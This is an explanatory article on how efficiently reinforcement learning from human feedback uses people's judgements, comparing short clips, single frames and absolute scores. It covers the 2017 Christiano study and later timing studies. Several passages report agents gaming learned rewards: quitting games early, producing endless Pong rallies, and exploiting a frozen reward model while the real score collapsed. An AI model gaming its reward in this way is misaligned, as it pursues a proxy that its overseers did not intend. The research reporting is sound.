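# Sample efficiency of human feedback: comparing short clips, single states and absolute scores when teaching agents

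## Learning a reward from human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer program using people's judgements of what it does. People watch some of the program's attempts and report which are good, rather than programming the behaviour or performing it themselves. Their time is expensive, so researchers ask how much the program learns from each answer, which they call sample efficiency. This depends a good deal on the form of the question. A person can look at a single moment, a second or two of video or an entire attempt, and can either pick the better of two or give one a score.

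Ordinary reinforcement learning does not need a person to judge the agent, which is the program being trained. At each step, the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action, and receives a number (the reward) that measures how well the step went. Its rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. The sum of the rewards over an attempt, or part of one, is the return, and training adjusts the policy to make the return as large as possible. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the state is the picture on the screen, the actions move the character, and the reward is the points the game awards.

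Unlike games, most tasks have no built-in score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives a household robot and a car in busy city traffic as examples where nobody has a formula for the right reward. A simple formula often makes things worse, because the agent finds behaviour that scores well but that no one wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but not for a robot whose many joints work nothing like a human body. Often a person can only recognise good behaviour when they see it.

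Having a person reward the agent at every step would take too long. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to keep level with the other cars in the driving game Enduro, which took 4 million frames of play. At one second per frame, a person would need about 46 days without a break to score them all. The paper's standard runs on Atari games lasted 50 million steps, which would take about 19 months to score at the same rate.

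### The reward-model loop

The usual solution is to have the person judge a small sample and let a second program extrapolate. It runs as a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system records its trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions.
2. A person judges a small part of what the system recorded. Each recorded answer is a label.
3. A learning algorithm fits a reward model to all the labels so far. The reward model is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and predicts the reward.
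4. The agent trains on the predicted rewards, exactly as it would on points from a game, and the changed policy produces new trajectories to judge.

The last step saves human effort because the reward model predicts a reward for every frame the agent meets, including the vast majority that no person sees. In the Enduro case, about 1,300 human answers replaced 4 million scores. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the person also need not be present continuously, because the agent can keep practising between answers.

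One of the two decisions in setting up such a loop is what to show the trainer. A single state takes only a moment to look at but may leave out everything that explains it. A clip, which is a short stretch of a trajectory, shows some movement and some consequences. A whole run shows how the attempt turned out, and Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that judging sequences is less demanding than judging single actions because the trainer can go by the outcome. But the longer the item, the more steps share one answer, and the harder it is to work out which of them were responsible for it, a problem called credit assignment.

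The other decision is what to ask. In a comparison, the person says which of two items is better, and in a rating, the person scores one item on an absolute scale. A rating requires only one item and shows how good it is, provided the person uses the scale consistently over time. A comparison needs no scale, but it requires two items and doesn't show how much better one is. The two decisions are independent, so a person can rate a single frame or compare two whole runs.

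### From answers to rewards

Suppose a person has watched two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and picked one. The reward model $\hat r$ predicts a reward for every step, and adding these up gives each clip a predicted return:

$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

To get from returns to answers, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues apply it to clips as follows:

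$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)+\exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)\right]\right)}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers the first clip, and it depends only on the difference between the two returns. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap in points between two players predicting how often one beats the other.

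Suppose the reward model predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 for the three steps of one clip, a return of 1.5, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 for the steps of another, a return of 0.5. The returns differ by 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the person is predicted to prefer the first clip 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal returns would give 50%.

Fitting the reward model means finding the $\hat r$ under which the recorded answers are as probable as possible. In practice the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss over all recorded pairs:

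$$L_{\text{comparison}}=-\sum\left[\mu\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+(1-\mu)\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if the second, and ½ for a tie. In the example, choosing the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss, and choosing the second, which the model gave a lower probability, adds 1.31. If the person chooses the second, the algorithm pushes every predicted reward in the first clip down and every one in the second clip up, all equally. How far each prediction moves depends on the network, because all the steps share its weights. A single comparison therefore doesn't reveal which step was responsible for the choice. The algorithm can learn this only when similar steps appear in many clips, alongside different steps.

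People also make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, which the plain formula does not allow for. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that an answer is random. This caps the predicted preference at 95% and lowers the 73% in the example to 71%.

For ratings the usual loss is simpler. If the person gives clip $\sigma$ the score $y$, the algorithm minimises the squared error:

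$$L_{\text{rating}}=\sum\left(\hat R(\sigma)-y\right)^2$$

If a person gives the first clip a score of 2 and the model predicts 1.5, the squared error is 0.25. The prediction has to match the score itself, whereas comparisons between clips of equal length fix the rewards only up to a constant added to every step. For example, adding 10 to every predicted reward raises the returns to 31.5 and 30.5. The difference is still 1 and the predicted preference is still 73%, but the squared error on the score rises from 0.25 to about 870. Doubling all the rewards, however, raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%, so the consistency of people's choices determines the scale of the rewards, as long as the Bradley–Terry assumption about their errors is right.

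Christiano and colleagues deal with the constant shift in the predicted rewards by rescaling them to an average of zero. The shift is harmless if all attempts last equally long, because it adds the same amount to each and does not change which policy is best. If the agent can end an attempt early, a negative shift favours quitting, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that left a game prematurely to avoid negative rewards. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their 2017 experiments because an ending itself reveals something about the goal, so this problem could not arise there.

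### Where the methods came from

In an influential early method, a trainer rated the agent's behaviour while it was running. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) tested the method on Tetris, and *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) set out the full framework. The trainer watches the screen and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent fits a model to these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not add up predictions over future steps, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's later effects when judging it.

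Nine people trained Tetris agents, and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Tetris trainers had more than a second per move, enough time to judge each placement separately. In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for people to label each action, so the software spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. In their instructions to Tetris trainers, Knox and Stone estimated about 10 minutes for practice and about 15 for the real session. This takes little human time, but the agent improves only while someone is giving feedback, so the method suits tasks that an agent can learn in a few games rather than tasks that take 4 million frames.

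Comparisons of whole runs came out of swarm robotics, where a designer knows what the swarm should do but can neither write a reward for the individual robot nor demonstrate its part. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), the robot shows a run, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and an algorithm uses the rankings to estimate how good any run is. The robot then uses the estimate to look for a better policy. In a simulated maze, the robot had to show the expert 39 runs on average to reach the goal, against 140 when the search relied on the expert's preferences alone. The expert still had to judge runs of 2,000 steps each.

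A year later, in *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) reduced the question to a yes-or-no judgement of whether a new run was better than the best so far. Their algorithm chose each new run based on how much improvement it expected from the answer. On two small tasks, it took about 15 answers to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration. In the third paper in the series, *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) added a model of the user's mistakes, which are more likely when two runs are close in quality. They also acknowledged that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely.

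The benchmark tests in all three papers used a simulated teacher instead of a person: a program that answers from a known rule, such as preferring the run that came closer to the goal. The results therefore show how many correct or artificially noisy answers the algorithms need, but not whether a person who has watched two long runs can still say which was better. The 2011 and 2012 papers both end by remarking that an expert may like or dislike a run because of some part of it.

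In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) showed the teacher two short clips that began in the same state and asked which was more like the desired behaviour. Most clips lasted 10 or 20 steps, but those from a bicycle simulator with a very fine time scale lasted 300, which is a few seconds of riding. They called short pairs "an intuitive and manageable object for experts to assess". This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, because here too a simulated teacher gave every answer, by measuring how far each clip strayed from a hand-designed target policy.

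The shared starting state makes the comparison fair, but it requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state and, as Akrour and colleagues objected in 2014, some prior knowledge of which states are worth starting from. Christiano and colleagues dropped the shared starting state in 2017, when they showed clips to real people and fitted the rewards with neural networks.

### Three meanings of efficiency

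A feedback budget may be set in labels or in hours, and a method that needs fewer labels can take more hours, or the reverse. Efficiency can be measured as the agent's improvement per label (one recorded answer), per frame of footage people watched, or per minute they worked.

Whether clips or single frames are more efficient can depend on whether efficiency is measured per label, per frame watched or per minute of human time. In a hypothetical example, an agent learns a task equally well from 1,000 comparisons of single frames or 100 comparisons of 25-frame clips. The clips need a tenth as many labels, but people have to watch 5,000 frames instead of 2,000. If a pair of frames takes three seconds to judge and a pair of clips takes four, the clips take under 7 minutes in total and the single frames take 50. But if the clips are so confusing that each pair takes 40 seconds, they take 67 minutes,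 which is longer than the single frames.

Researchers who use a simulated teacher can count labels and frames, but they have no human time to measure, which matters when comparing studies. Christiano and colleagues write that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times as much human time, because their clips were much shorter than whole runs. They surely did use less time per comparison, but a rule answered the questions in the older benchmark tests, so the human time for those tests can only be an estimate.

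Choosing between two clips conveys at most one bit, while scoring a clip on a ten-point scale can convey up to 3.3 bits and requires watching one clip instead of two. In theory, ratings therefore provide more information per label and per frame. How much of that advantage remains per minute of a person's time depends on how consistently people use the scale and how long they take to choose a score.

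## The 2017 experiment with clips, single frames and scores

The claim that comparing short clips takes the least human effort to teach an agent comes mostly from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In their introduction, they write that people found comparisons easier to give than scores in some tasks, and that comparing two short clips is nearly as fast as comparing two single states and significantly more helpful. Their experiments tested how helpful each kind of answer is. Their remarks about ease and speed come from their experience of running the study, and the only supporting measurement they published is one average response time.

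### How people gave their answers

The experiment used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The robots included Hopper (a single leg that has to hop to the right), Half-Cheetah (a two-legged runner), and Ant (which has four legs). Every task comes with a reward function, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On Atari they also blacked out the on-screen score, because the reward model could otherwise have learned to read it.

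Most of the answers came from contractors who did not know the tasks or the algorithm. A contractor saw two clips side by side and pressed an arrow key for left, right, tie or "can't tell", and the software discarded the pairs marked "can't tell". The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot, and the Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps. The instructions for Hopper defined the better clip as the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. For Atari, contractors first played the game for five minutes. They then judged only what happened in the clip, ignoring how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached.

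Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. Each robot task used 700 human answers, or 35 minutes to an hour of work at that speed, and each Atari game used 5,500. Christiano and colleagues report a range of 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. Giving 5,500 answers in 5 hours would take about 3.3 seconds per answer.

Rahtz, a programmer who rebuilt the system independently and published the code as *learning from human preferences*, worked more slowly, taking about an hour to collect the first 500 comparisons on the driving game Enduro, or roughly 7 seconds each. Rahtz's interface required typing a letter and pressing enter, which may explain some of the difference. Labelling speed was the main bottleneck in that project.

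### Human answers against simulated ones

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with a simulated teacher, which always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, 700 of these labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. To get the same results, people had to answer at least as many questions as the simulated teacher, and at most about twice as many. On Ant, though, human answers did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

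On most Atari games, 5,500 human answers did as well as the same number of perfect simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300. Christiano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: people made mistakes, contractors working on the same agent judged differently, and the answers came in bursts, which concentrated them on a few stages of the agent's learning. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, human answers worked better than simulated ones. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the true reward at first, but people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

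Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the failures more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback*, a blog post for the general public. They wrote that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout.

These comparisons between people and the simulated teacher are fairly weak evidence. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the simulated results are averages of five runs on the robots and three on Atari. Single runs can be very misleading here. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) reports that settings that had worked on a very simple task succeeded in only one of three repeats. Also, for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Half-Cheetah, one of the 2017 paper's authors gave the answers because time was short. Still, a follow-up with several of the same authors, *Reward learning from human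 preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), had similar results. It trained agents on nine games, starting from human demonstrations. Human answers beat simulated ones in one game, did about as well in most, and did clearly worse in three.

With 1,400 simulated labels, the robots did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself, although the labels only compared clips by that reward. Christiano and colleagues think the learned reward was "slightly better shaped", meaning that it also credited behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. One conference reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and wanted a more rigorous analysis. Rahtz provides some informal support for it. In Pong, a reward model that Rahtz trained on simulated comparisons seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, which earns nothing in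 the game itself. One would expect this if a single answer covers a whole clip, because the steps leading up to a point share the credit for it.

### Teaching a backflip

The best-known result comes from a task with no reward function. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Half-Cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. The authors made the comparisons themselves. Because there was no true reward to measure, the evidence of success is a set of videos.

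According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflipping robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during that hour of human work. The OpenAI team also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand. The function worked, but they considered the result much less elegant. For this one behaviour, comparisons took less human time than programming, at least when the people answering knew exactly what they wanted to see.

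### Clips against single frames

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and leave the rest alone, to find out which parts of the method mattered. All the ablations used simulated labels, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game.

One ablation cut the clips to a single step. The agents learned much less from the same number of comparisons, and matching the results from full-length clips would have required "significantly more comparisons". The paper includes learning curves for this ablation but no estimate of how many more comparisons would be needed.

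The experiment compared clips and single frames using equal numbers of labels but very unequal amounts of footage. A set of 700 comparisons covers 1,400 steps of behaviour with single frames and between 21,000 and 84,000 with clips, so it is unsurprising that the clips did better. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that, in general, longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip and significantly less helpful per frame.

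Whether clips are also better per minute of judging time depends on how long each pair takes to judge. The paper reports only that clips were nearly as fast to judge as single frames, and it gives no timings for single frames.

Single frames probably worked better with the simulated teacher than they would with real people. The true rewards on these tasks depend on speeds as well as positions, and the simulated teacher had access to both. A person looking at a still picture of a running robot can't see how fast it is moving, or even in which direction.

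Christiano and colleagues compared single frames with clips only on the robot tasks. They did not try single frames on Atari because their reward model for those games takes four consecutive frames as input. They do report that people often found longer clips easier to compare in the games, since longer clips give more context.

### A rule for choosing the length

Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. With longer clips, the time they needed increased roughly linearly with clip length. The experimenters tried to choose the shortest clip length for which this was true, which was between 1 and 2 seconds.

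To illustrate the rule with made-up numbers, suppose a pair of clips takes 3 seconds to judge at any clip length up to 1.5 seconds, and that beyond this the judging time doubles whenever the length doubles. Suppose also that doubling the length always makes an answer 50% more useful. Going from 0.75 to 1.5 seconds then adds no judging time, so learning per minute rises by 50%. Going from 1.5 to 3 seconds makes each answer 50% more useful again but doubles the time it takes, so learning per minute falls by a quarter. The best length is therefore 1.5 seconds, the longest a clip can be before judging takes more time.

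The rule is exact only if judging time becomes proportional to clip length. If people spend a fixed second or two getting their bearings in every pair, somewhat longer clips can be worth the extra time, because fewer pairs mean fewer such delays. Christiano and colleagues did not publish the timings. In the conference version, they write more cautiously that going below 1 to 2 seconds did not save much labelling time "in early experiments", and so "seems less efficient" per second of human time.

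The right clip length also varies with the task and the question. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated Hopper clips of up to 200 steps because 50 steps were too few to judge the behaviour, whereas the 2017 robot clips had at most 60. *SP3O* (2026) derives a similar trade-off mathematically. One-step clips leave an error that never goes away, while longer clips mean fewer clips for the same number of steps watched.

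### Comparisons against scores

Another ablation replaced comparisons with scores. The simulated teacher, in effect a rater who never makes a mistake, reported the exact total reward of a clip, and the algorithm fitted the reward model to these totals by minimising squared error.

Comparisons worked much better than exact totals on the robot tasks, even though a total contains far more information than a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the rewards, which varies a lot on these tasks. Suppose the reward model is 10% off on two clips, one with a true total of 2 and the other with a total of 40. The squared errors are 0.04 and 16, so the second clip counts 400 times as much, and the model can end up inaccurate about the differences between poor clips, which an agent needs to learn from early in training. No single comparison can dominate like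 this, because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in predicted returns is never more than 1, however wrong the model is about a pair.

On Atari, the experimenters clipped the reward at each step to between −1 and 1, so the reward model effectively only had to predict its sign. This removed the problem of scale and, with it, the advantage of comparisons. Comparisons and scores still gave significantly different results from game to game, but neither was consistently better.

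The ablation's robot result shows that squared error works poorly when rewards differ greatly in size. It doesn't show whether people should compare clips rather than rate them, because the simulated rater gave exact totals, not ratings from 1 to 10. A person using that scale can't give one clip a score 400 times as large as another's, so human ratings avoid much of the problem that exact totals had. But human ratings are also less consistent than the simulated rater's totals.

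Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it "much easier" to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks and new behaviours such as the backflip. They do not report how often people contradicted themselves in either format, or how long people took to give a score.

### Which clips to show, and when

The system trained three reward models on different samples of people's answers, drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This was meant to avoid asking questions whose answers the models could already predict. But some tasks went better when the experimenters picked pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues later found that selecting pairs by disagreement had no benefit on Atari, and went back to random pairs. Rahtz did the same, and found that training was more likely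 to succeed without the selection.

The timing of the labels mattered much more. In the normal procedure, a quarter of the robot comparisons and the first 500 on Atari showed an untrained agent, and the rest followed at a decreasing rate as the agent improved. When the experimenters instead collected all the labels at the start, the agents did poorly. In Pong, where each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any. This produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

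This happens because the reward model stays fixed while the agent improves and reaches situations that never appeared in the early clips. In those situations, the reward model has to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explain that it can overestimate the reward there, which draws the agent towards them. An untrained Pong player presumably loses far more points than it wins, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but very little about what should happen after a long rally.

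Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in three. In those three, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. They found that agents persistently exploited the reward model in this way only when the feedback had stopped. While people are still giving feedback, they soon see the exploit in the clips and can mark it down. So the same number of answers can be much less useful if a person gives them all at the start.

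### What the answers cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of an Atari run. About 5,000 labels take roughly 5 hours, which costs about $36 at the US minimum wage. Training took a day on a computer that rented for about $700 a month, so computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost nearly as much as labeling.

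That conclusion depends on cheap and quick labour. At Rahtz's speed of 7 seconds per answer, the same 5,000 labels would take about 10 hours and cost about $70. If the task needed an expert at $100 an hour, even the original 5 hours would cost $500, twenty times as much as the computing. Leike and two colleagues, who all co-wrote the paper, said that the number of pairs needed, several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall for real-world problems.

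The paper's abstract also exists in two versions that differ on how much of the agent's behaviour people had to judge. Christiano and colleagues put it at less than 1% of the agent's interactions in the preprint and about 0.1% on the conference website. The first figure fits the published numbers better. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make 275,000 steps, which is 0.55% of a run of 50 million. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of the robot's 70 hours.

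## Comparing or scoring: time and error per answer

The 2017 paper did not test comparisons against scores with human judges. Other researchers have timed both kinds of answer and counted the mistakes, mostly on simpler material than clips of agents.

A comparison carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, while a score from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits. An answer carries the maximum only if the person makes no mistakes. Suppose each of two items is equally likely to be the better one. If people pick the right one 94% of the time, each answer carries about 0.67 bits. At 82% it carries about 0.32 bits, and at 50% it carries none. Mistakes also reduce the information in a score, so a comparison can carry more information than a score if people make far fewer mistakes when they compare.

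### Seven tasks asked both ways

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested comparing against scoring in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. A hundred people did each task, for 20 cents each. The researchers randomly gave each person either a scoring version or a comparing version of the same questions. In one task, scorers estimated what fraction of a box each of 25 circles filled, while comparers saw the circles in pairs and picked the one with the larger fraction.

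To count errors in the same way for both groups, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons. They compared the scores a person gave to consecutive items and checked whether the right item scored higher, counting a tie as half an error. Two tasks, rating advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, had no right answers, so for those the error is how often people disagreed.

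| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% (17%) | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% (20%) | 84 s | 305 s (144 s) |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% (42%) | 144 s (316 s) | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% (29%) | 66 s | 134 s |
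| Product taglines | 29% (44%) | 31% (42%) | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% (31%) | 27% (35%) | 105 s | 185 s |

For the circles, the error rates of 6% and 18% correspond to the 0.67 and 0.32 bits above, so one direct comparison gave about twice as much information on which circle was larger as a pair of scores did. The scores also contain some information about how much larger it was, which this calculation leaves out.

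The figures in brackets come from a later version of the table in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), which changed several entries. The largest change is in the distance task, where the scorers' error fell from 46% to 20%. The 144 seconds listed in 2014 for comparing spelling mistakes appears in 2015 as the time for scoring distances, so one version probably has it in the wrong place. In the later table, comparisons still have fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, but in four of those the difference is only 2 to 4 percentage points. In the seventh task, the taglines, people disagreed slightly less when scoring than when comparing.

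Comparing was quicker in every task in both versions. However, the times are medians for a whole task, and the two groups may have given different numbers of answers. Ten photographs need ten scores, but only five comparisons if each photograph appears in one pair. If the age task used five pairs, each comparison took 6.2 seconds and each score took 7, so most of the time saved came from giving fewer answers.

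Shah and colleagues also tested how well several people's answers combine. For three tasks, they repeatedly drew five scorers and five comparers at random and estimated every item's value from each group's answers. The estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of those from scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat less for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two groups had made errors at similar rates, the squared errors were nearly equal (0.358 against 0.350). The comparers had spent less time, so comparisons did better per minute than these figures show.

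### Why sorting the scores is not the same

One argument from information theory is that comparisons can never be better than scores. Sorting the scores gives every comparison, and by the data-processing inequality, no calculation can add information to the data it starts from. Comparisons worked out from scores therefore can't contain more information than the scores.

This is true, but it applies only to comparisons worked out from scores. It would also apply to direct comparisons if people made them by silently scoring both items and choosing the one with the higher score. Direct comparisons should then produce about as many errors as sorting the scores. In Shah's experiments, sorting the scores usually produced more errors, so people seem to judge differently when they see two items together.

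The simulated teacher in the 2017 experiments gave exact totals, so the inequality does apply to it, and the advantage of comparisons there came from how the algorithm used the totals.

### How accurate comparisons have to be

Comparisons carry less detail than scores, so Shah and colleagues then asked how much less noisy they must be to make up for it. In their model, each of $d$ items has a hidden value between $-B$ and $B$. A score is the item's value plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. In a comparison, the person perceives the difference between two values plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, and reports only which item seems better. People give $n$ answers in total, spread evenly over the items or pairs.

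The theorem concerns the minimax risk, which is the average squared error of the best possible estimation method in the situation that is worst for it. Theorem 1 gives this risk per item, provided $n$ is large enough:

$$\text{scores:}\quad \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{comparisons:}\quad \text{between}\;\; 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\;\;\text{and}\;\;\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

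$$\kappa=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. So $\kappa$ is the chance that a person correctly compares the best and worst possible items, multiplied by the chance that they get it wrong. It is at most ¼, and it approaches zero as the chance of a correct comparison approaches one.

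Both errors grow in proportion to the number of items and shrink in proportion to the number of answers. Once there are enough answers for the theorem to apply, collecting more does not change whether comparing or scoring is better. That depends only on the noise and the range of values.

The constants are too loose to decide between comparisons and scores, though. The upper limit for comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower one. The theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only when the standard deviation of the noise in scores is at least nine times that of the noise in comparisons, and it guarantees that scores are better only when that ratio is below one seventieth. Most real cases presumably lie between these thresholds. The 2015 paper doesn't specify the constants and leaves finding the exact boundary to future work.

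Shah and colleagues advise trying both comparisons and scores on a few questions with known answers, measuring the noise in each, and using comparisons if their noise is low enough. The theorem doesn't give an exact threshold for the noise, but a simpler case does.

### The break-even time

Suppose we want to estimate the gap between two items' values, which are nearly equal. Assume a person's impression of each item is its true value plus normally distributed noise with variance $s^2$. Fisher information measures how much an answer contributes to this estimate. For a simple measurement, it is one divided by the variance.

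If the person scores both items on a continuous scale, the difference between the scores estimates the gap with variance $2s^2$. The two scores give information $0.5/s^2$, or $0.25/s^2$ per score.

If the person compares the items instead, they pick the one that left the better impression. When the items are equal, they pick either one half the time. As the gap grows from zero, the probability of picking the better item rises at a rate of $0.282/s$ per unit of gap. The information in a yes-or-no answer is this rate squared, divided by the probability of one answer times the probability of the other:

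$$I_{\text{score}}=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2s^2}=\frac{0.25}{s^2}\qquad\qquad I_{\text{comparison}}=\frac{(0.282/s)^2}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}\approx\frac{0.32}{s^2}$$

The comparison gives 64% of the information in the two scores but requires one answer instead of two. It therefore gives about 1.27 times as much information as a single score, so it is more efficient only if it takes less than about 1.27 times as long.

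This limit falls quickly if one item is clearly better. If people pick the better item 84% of the time, a comparison has to take less than 0.88 times as long as a score. If they pick it 98% of the time, the limit is 0.26, because nearly unanimous answers give little information about the size of the gap. A coarse rating scale raises the limit because rounding adds noise to the scores. If the points on the scale are $2s$ apart, the limit for nearly equal items rises to about 1.7.

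### How long people take

Whether comparisons meet the limit depends on how people spend their time. A comparison can take nearly twice as long as a score if most of the time goes to watching or reading, unless people watch both clips at once. It may be quicker if they spend most of the time deciding on an answer.

Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, had five people judge paintings, which can be seen at a glance. Comparisons took 10.71 seconds on average, 39% of the 27.28 seconds that ratings took. Software developers in *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025) judged how much work programming tasks would need, and they were also quicker and more confident when comparing.

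Comparisons have less of an advantage when people have to read what they are judging. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged captions for pictures. Each rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading. Comparisons required roughly twice as much reading, and the two methods did not differ significantly in time. White and colleagues had people judge agents in both ways and found that comparisons took 1.62 times as long as ratings, above the limit of 1.27.

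In the largest of these studies, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged legal documents that an AI model had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per score. They preferred the document from the higher level in 67% of comparisons, while their scores put it ahead only 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

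Two features of the study gave comparisons a time advantage over scores. The lawyers scored with rubrics, checklists that award and deduct points, which take longer than choosing a single number. They also compared all three pairs from a set of three documents, so three comparisons required reading only three documents, the same as three scores. A person who sees two new clips in every comparison has to watch six clips to make three comparisons.

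The better documents also tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 further comparisons in which they reversed which document was longer. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance, or roughly 11 of the 17 percentage points above 50%. Some of this may reflect real quality, since thorough legal documents are often long. But the lawyers may also have answered quickly partly because they judged by length. Short answer times are less useful if people save the time by judging something easier than quality.

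### A scale that drifts

The break-even calculation assumes that the noise in each score is independent of the noise in the others. But a person's standards can change over a session, which shifts many scores in the same direction. If $v$ is the value of an item and $b(t)$ is how generous the person is at time $t$, the difference between two scores is:

$$y_1-y_2=(v_1-v_2)+\left[b(t_1)-b(t_2)\right]+\text{noise}$$

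In a comparison, the person judges both items at the same time, so $t_1=t_2$ and the generosity cancels out.

Suppose someone scores an agent's clips from 1 to 10 and gets stricter as the agent improves. They give a 5 to an early clip that deserves a 4 and, an hour later, a 5 to a clip that deserves a 6. A reward model fitted to these scores gives the two clips equal reward, so the agent gains nothing from its improved behaviour. Collecting more scores from the same person at the same two times averages out the noise but not the shift. If the person sees early and late clips in random order, the shift no longer favours either group. It then acts roughly like extra noise, and if its variance is also $s^2$, the break-even limit doubles to about 2.5.

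Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar problem. A score depends on an implicit baseline, the behaviour the person has come to expect from the agent. In a comparison, the other clip is the baseline, and the experimenter can choose it.

But the drift cancels only within each pair. If people compare early clips only with early clips and late ones only with late ones, their answers can't be used to tell whether the agent improved. A few comparisons between the groups help only a little. For 100 clips in two groups of 50 joined by a single pair, Shah and colleagues' limit on the total error is about 25 times as high as when people compare all pairs equally often, ignoring constants. Comparisons also don't protect against a change in what the person values. Someone who first prefers fast robots and later prefers upright ones will choose differently between the same two clips.

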